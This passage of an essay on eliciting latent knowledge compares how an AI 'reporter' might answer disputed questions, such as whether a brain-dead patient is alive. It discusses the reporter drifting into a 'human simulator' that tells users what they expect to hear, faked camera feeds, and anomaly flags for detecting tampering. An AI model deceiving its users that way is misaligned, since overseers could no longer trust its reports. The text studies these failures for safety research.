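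One could make the assumption true by definition, by calling a question unambiguous only if all informed people would answer it alike. The argument then depends on whether safety ever requires answering a question on which informed people would disagree. ARC argues that doubt about whether people are alive, healthy or happy is already a sign of trouble. That is right for the patient, because the physician, the relative and the court all agree that something terrible has happened to her, so even the answer "ambiguous" would be a useful warning.

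The argument is weaker for a plan that affects millions of people. Some patients will be in this condition under any plan, so overseers can't reject every plan that includes one. Suppose one plan keeps a hundred such patients on ventilators and another disconnects them. The relative would say the second plan kills a hundred people, and the physician would say it kills nobody. Overseers can't compare the plans' safety without choosing between these descriptions.

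ARC could reply that people already have this dispute and can settle it through their own institutions, as long as the reporter tells them how many patients each plan affects. That seems right for the disasters ARC worries about most. If everyone has died and the cameras show a recording, the physician and the relative will agree on what happened. "Happy" is a harder case, because people disagree more about words for emotions and many ordinary lives are borderline. A plan could leave people in a state that some would call contentment and others numbness, and the ambiguity would not stand out as a sign of trouble.

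ARC's other proposal for border cases is to trace causes backwards until the ambiguity disappears, as with the strawberry. The patient's chest rises because a ventilator pushes air into her lungs. She is on the ventilator because she bled after an operation and her brain lost its supply of oxygen. Before the operation, she was alive by everyone's standard. All three questioners could accept each step of this history, and it would expose a faked video or a deliberate injury. But they would still disagree about whether she is alive now.

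Tracing causes also works best when people share an idea of what normally causes what. If a reporter says that the house warmed up in the normal way, Bill and his neighbour will each imagine a different normal way. Some categories don't depend on a distinctive history, since a weed and a crop can grow from the same packet of seed. Tracing causes therefore restores much of ARC's protection against deception, but not a common answer to questions of classification.

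### Experts' concepts with an explanation

If people do need an answer to a disputed question, designers could train the reporter on experts' labels and have it explain each answer in everyday words. It would tell all three questioners, "No. She has died by neurological criteria, and the ventilator is keeping her heart beating."

Many laypeople want to follow experts on diseases and substances, and the explanation also tells the relative that the heart is beating, which is what matters to her. But it omits the fact about the hormone, which the court's answer depends on. The opening "No" also makes a decision by the medical profession sound like a measurement.

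Designers must also choose among the experts. American and British doctors, for example, use slightly different criteria for death. Designers could have the reporter name the standard in its answer, as in "dead by the tests that American hospitals use", which removes much of the objection. The relative would also learn from this that other standards exist, so she may reasonably ask for the answer under hers.

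### A jury with chosen members

Designers could instead give several groups a say and decide openly how much weight each should have. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system of this kind for judging whether online comments are toxic. It learns to predict how each person who labelled the training data would rate a new comment. An operator chooses the jury's makeup, for example six men and six women divided evenly among four ethnic groups. The software repeatedly draws labellers who fit that description, predicts their ratings and combines the ratings into a verdict. It also shows each juror's predicted vote and finds the smallest change in the jury's membership that would reverse the verdict.

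Eighteen moderators of online communities used the system to design juries. Their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members found among the people in a large toxicity dataset. The change in makeup changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The system's predictions for individual jurors were off by an average of 0.62 rating points, compared with 1.05 for a model that predicts one rating for everyone. An error of 0.62 could still change a close vote.

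The main attraction of a jury is that somebody has to choose its members and can be asked to defend the choice. A majority vote among whoever happened to label the data also favours some people over others, but less visibly. In the patient's case, a jury of six physicians and five members of the relative's congregation would say "dead", but replacing one physician with another member of the congregation would change the verdict to "alive". The verdict alone doesn't show that one seat decided the matter, so displaying the individual votes is an important part of the method.

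Drawing jurors at random would avoid an argument over who should serve but could make the answers worse. Of the Ohio residents, 57% classified a living patient in a coma as dead, probably because they were mistaken about medicine. At that rate, a majority of eleven residents chosen at random would call the patient dead about 68% of the time.

Jury learning would also need a change to work in a reporter. Jurors judging toxicity can read the whole comment, but the SmartVault's jurors would see only the video. A system that predicted their votes from the video would be a human simulator of eleven people instead of one. Designers would have to predict how each juror would classify the situation if that juror knew everything relevant that the predictor had inferred.

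A jury's verdict is one of several ways to reflect a divided population. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pluralism in AI models. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the full range of reasonable answers, a steerable one adopts a particular perspective on request, and a distributional one gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. Researchers commonly use opinion surveys to test for distributional pluralism, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

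Distributional pluralism suits a model that stands in for survey respondents but would be strange in a reporter. A reporter that matched the Ohio residents' answers would call a brain-dead patient dead 86% of the time, so a relative who asked twice would get different answers about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

### The concepts of the person asking

A steerable reporter could answer each person in their own terms, so that each gets an answer to the question they meant to ask. It would tell the physician that the patient is dead, and tell the relative and the court that she is alive.

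To do this, the reporter has to learn what each person means, and it can't assume they use the usual word. Kabbach and Herbelot cite research on computer interfaces in which agreement about what to call a function was between 0.07 and 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement. A few sample judgments may not be enough either. Kabbach and Herbelot simulated pairs of speakers with models that learned word meanings from different texts. Matching a set of similarity ratings more closely did not reliably make the two models' overall systems of meaning more alike.

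The reporter and the user could also work out the meaning together. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) gives the example of someone asking an AI system to make a poster more appealing to a five-year-old. The system might interpret this as bright colours and cartoons, while the person wants less text and bolder shapes. In the paper's framework, the system shows the features it is considering and the value it intends for each. The person can add a missing feature, correct a value or change the priorities before the system tries again. A relative could similarly tell a reporter that the heartbeat is what matters to her.

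Subramonyam and colleagues do not assume that the displayed interpretation is faithful to the model's internal state. Faithfulness hardly matters for a poster, because the person can see whether the new version is better, but it matters much more for a reporter, whose users can't check the answer by looking.

The greatest danger is that a reporter that learns how a person uses words will also learn what that person expects to hear, and so become a human simulator. Suppose the relative sees the patient's hand move and asks, "Did she respond to my voice?" The predictor has inferred that the movement was a spinal reflex. A direct translator should answer no, because the patient did not respond in the ordinary sense the relative means. A simulator would answer yes, and training may well favour it if relatives rate the answers.

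Checking the answers for accuracy may not reveal the problem. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) examined whether language models follow an organisation's decision process as well as reach the same results. In one domain, models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how well they followed the process. Researchers would learn more from pairs of cases that look identical to the asker but differ in a hidden fact. Only a translator, not a simulator, would change its answer between the two. Researchers can build such pairs only where they know the hidden facts, so this test can't rule out a reporter that switches to simulation in cases no human understands.

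Even a perfect translator of this kind would have a serious drawback. The relative could get the answer that the patient is alive, while the physician gets the answer that she is dead. Even if they compared answers, they would not learn from them that they had asked different questions.

### One answer for each sense

The reporter could avoid this confusion by stating which sense of "dead" each answer uses. It would tell all three questioners that the patient is dead by her doctors' tests, alive if a heartbeat is enough, and alive under a literal reading of the statute because part of her brain still releases a hormone.

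In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a method for separating the senses of a word and testing whether a dispute is only about that word. The parties stop using the word and look for something they still disagree about. Settling that disagreement must at least partly settle the original dispute. If they can't find one, the dispute was probably verbal. For disputes about what something is, such as free will, they can replace the word with numbered versions, one for each definition, and see what they still disagree about.

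This test helps a reporter separate disagreements that need different treatment. If Ana and Ben stop saying "bowl", they have nothing left to dispute, because they agree that the vessel's ratio is 1.4. A separate answer for each of them is enough. Bill and his neighbour still disagree about how quickly a room will warm up, even if they stop talking about what a thermostat is. That is a question of fact, so the reporter should give them both the same answer.

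If the physician and the relative stop saying "alive" and "dead", they agree about the heartbeat, the breathing and the hormone. They may still disagree about whether the doctors should switch off the ventilator. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, observes that calling a dispute merely verbal seems to mean that people should declare it over. That would be premature here, because the physician and the relative still disagree about what they owe the patient, and no list of senses can settle that. Chalmers also allows that some concepts may be so basic that people have no simpler words for restating a dispute about them, and the "should" in this dispute may be an example.

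*Chalmers's Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control* accepts that the method is helpful but objects that it offers no theory of topics and assumes people control what their words mean. Both objections apply to a reporter. Someone has to decide which senses are still on the topic the relative asked about. And if the reporter says "alive if a heartbeat is enough", the relative may repeat only the word "alive", which other people will understand in their own way. The reporter could avoid "alive" and list only the facts, but then the court would have to work out how they bear on the statute.

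A model could help suggest the senses. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, used a separate model for each community and another to merge their outputs. But a range of perspectives can include factual mistakes. Asked whether the diamond is in the vault, such a model might include the view of an onlooker deceived by the fake video, so a reporter should take the facts from the predictor and vary only the meaning of the words.

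Another drawback is that answers can get long. A question with five words that each have two senses has 2⁵ = 32 readings. Most readings will usually give the same answer, and the reporter can mention only the senses that change it. But it has to know the senses in advance. If nobody told it about the statute, it would leave out the court's answer, and the list would still look complete.

### New concepts for people to learn

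The predictor may also use distinctions that people have no concept for. Narrow elicitation leaves these out, but people could try to learn them. Chess is a good place to test whether they can, because programs have played better than any human for many years.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found signs of such unfamiliar concepts in a chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy from the network's early layers but only 50–65% from its deeper ones.

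Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach such concepts to people. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself. At each turn it compares possible lines of play, and the researchers looked for what distinguishes the line it chooses from those it rejects. They represented a concept as a vector *v* in the network's activations, and searched for the *v* with the smallest total of absolute entries that satisfies

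v · activations in the chosen line ≥ v · activations in a rejected line

at every step. This encourages a vector with few non-zero entries.

They then tested whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from example positions, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Of the rest, they dropped 27.1% because AlphaZero's games did not represent those concepts better than human games did.

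Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Without being told what the concepts were, each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of them, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
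| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because if each concept counts as one observation, this mix of rises, ties and falls can't give a standard error below about 0.3.

The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied ordinary AlphaZero positions, though the researchers made that comparison with the weaker program. They acknowledge that the players may partly have learned to look for surprising moves in general, and they describe the result as a proof of concept. The result is reasonable evidence that exceptional experts can learn something from a machine's internal state without a name or definition for it. It doesn't show that the players grouped positions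 exactly as AlphaZero does, because they could have solved the puzzles with a somewhat different concept.

In most fields, people would need words as well as examples. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose new words that people and models can share. Some would express human concepts to a model and others a model's concepts to people. If a network has a feature that roughly tracks sentiment, they would call it "sentimentₘ" to remind researchers that it may differ from the human idea. They argue that new words are better than longer descriptions in existing words, because people would find it hard to talk about buildings if they had to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and because a single word combines easily with others, as in "houseboat".

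A follow-up experiment shows that a model's own definition can help but also mislead. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added a word to Gemma, an open language model, and trained only the numbers that represent it. They trained one such word on single-sentence answers, and when they asked Gemma for synonyms, it suggested "lack", among others. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Google's Gemini, which had not learned the new word, the same request cut the median from 37 sentences to 4.

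For these models, then, "lack" can mean something like "brief", which no English speaker would guess. Across seven trained words, replacing the new word with a longer description that Gemma had written produced 83% of the intended change in its answers, compared with 92% for the new words themselves. This is encouraging, but it only measures how the descriptions affect a model. To find out whether people understand the descriptions, researchers would have to show them to people and then test those people on new examples.

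In the patient's case, the predictor might track a state that no current test captures, such as how far her brain could still recover under treatments that don't exist yet. A physician could perhaps learn this concept from many examples, but the relative would have to learn it while making decisions at the bedside. "Brain death" was once a new concept, and many medical staff still hadn't mastered it two decades later. Even if everyone learned the new concept, the reporter could report only that the patient was in that state, and people would still have to decide whether to count her as alive.

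### Flags for abnormal causes

A system could also warn people that something unusual has happened without describing it. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* aims to do this by examining how the predictor reaches its forecast. Researchers start with cases they trust, such as nights when the diamond stayed in the vault, and study the computations that lead the predictor to forecast a diamond on camera. If the predictor later forecasts the same picture through different computations, perhaps because it predicts that someone will play a recording, the system issues a warning.

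Nobody has to define "tampering" for this to work, so disagreements like Ana and Ben's matter less. People still have to agree on which cases are normal, but that may be easier than agreeing on a definition, since people tend to disagree less about typical cases, as they did with Labov's containers.

Like a concept, the choice of normal cases still partly determines which cases the system groups together. If the trusted cases are people who breathe on their own, the system will flag the patient, because a machine is moving her chest. It will also flag someone under anaesthetic who will wake up within the hour. If the trusted cases include patients in intensive care, it may flag neither. Either way, the physician, the relative and the court get no answer to their question. But if someone had made the heart monitor replay an old recording, all of them would want the warning, even though they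 disagree about death.

Harmless changes could also trigger flags, since a new pump or camera could alter the predictor's computations as much as an attack does. Designers therefore have to decide which differences matter. Making the system less sensitive to avoid false alarms may cause it to miss a real attack, while investigating every flag may require a translator after all to find out what happened. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to narrow elicitation, which can't distinguish random noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand. A flag alone couldn't either, though it could lead someone to reject the plan.

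Designers can combine several of these options. They could use flags to detect deception, for instance, and give separate answers when a word has more than one sense. The table compares the options individually.

| Target | Who must agree | What is lost | How a failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions everyone answers alike | All relevant groups, on the answers to every question kept | Answers to disputed questions | Groups that know the same facts reject each other's answer to a question that had seemed safe |
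| Experts' concepts with an explanation | The experts, and whoever selects them | Facts that matter only under other people's concepts | Lay readers draw wrong conclusions about the facts from a correct answer |
| A chosen jury | Those who decide how to fill the seats | Minority answers, unless the votes are visible | Replacing one or two jurors reverses many answers |
| The asker's concepts | The reporter's model of the asker and the asker | A common answer that people can quote to each other | The answer stays the same when a hidden fact changes |
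| One answer for each sense | Those who draw up the list of senses | Short answers | A user's sense is missing from the list |
| New concepts | Teachers and learners, on new examples | Answers for people who have not had the training | Learners do well on the examples they studied and badly on new ones |
| Flags for abnormal causes | Those who choose the normal cases | A description of what happened | The system flags harmless changes or misses tampering that testers have staged |
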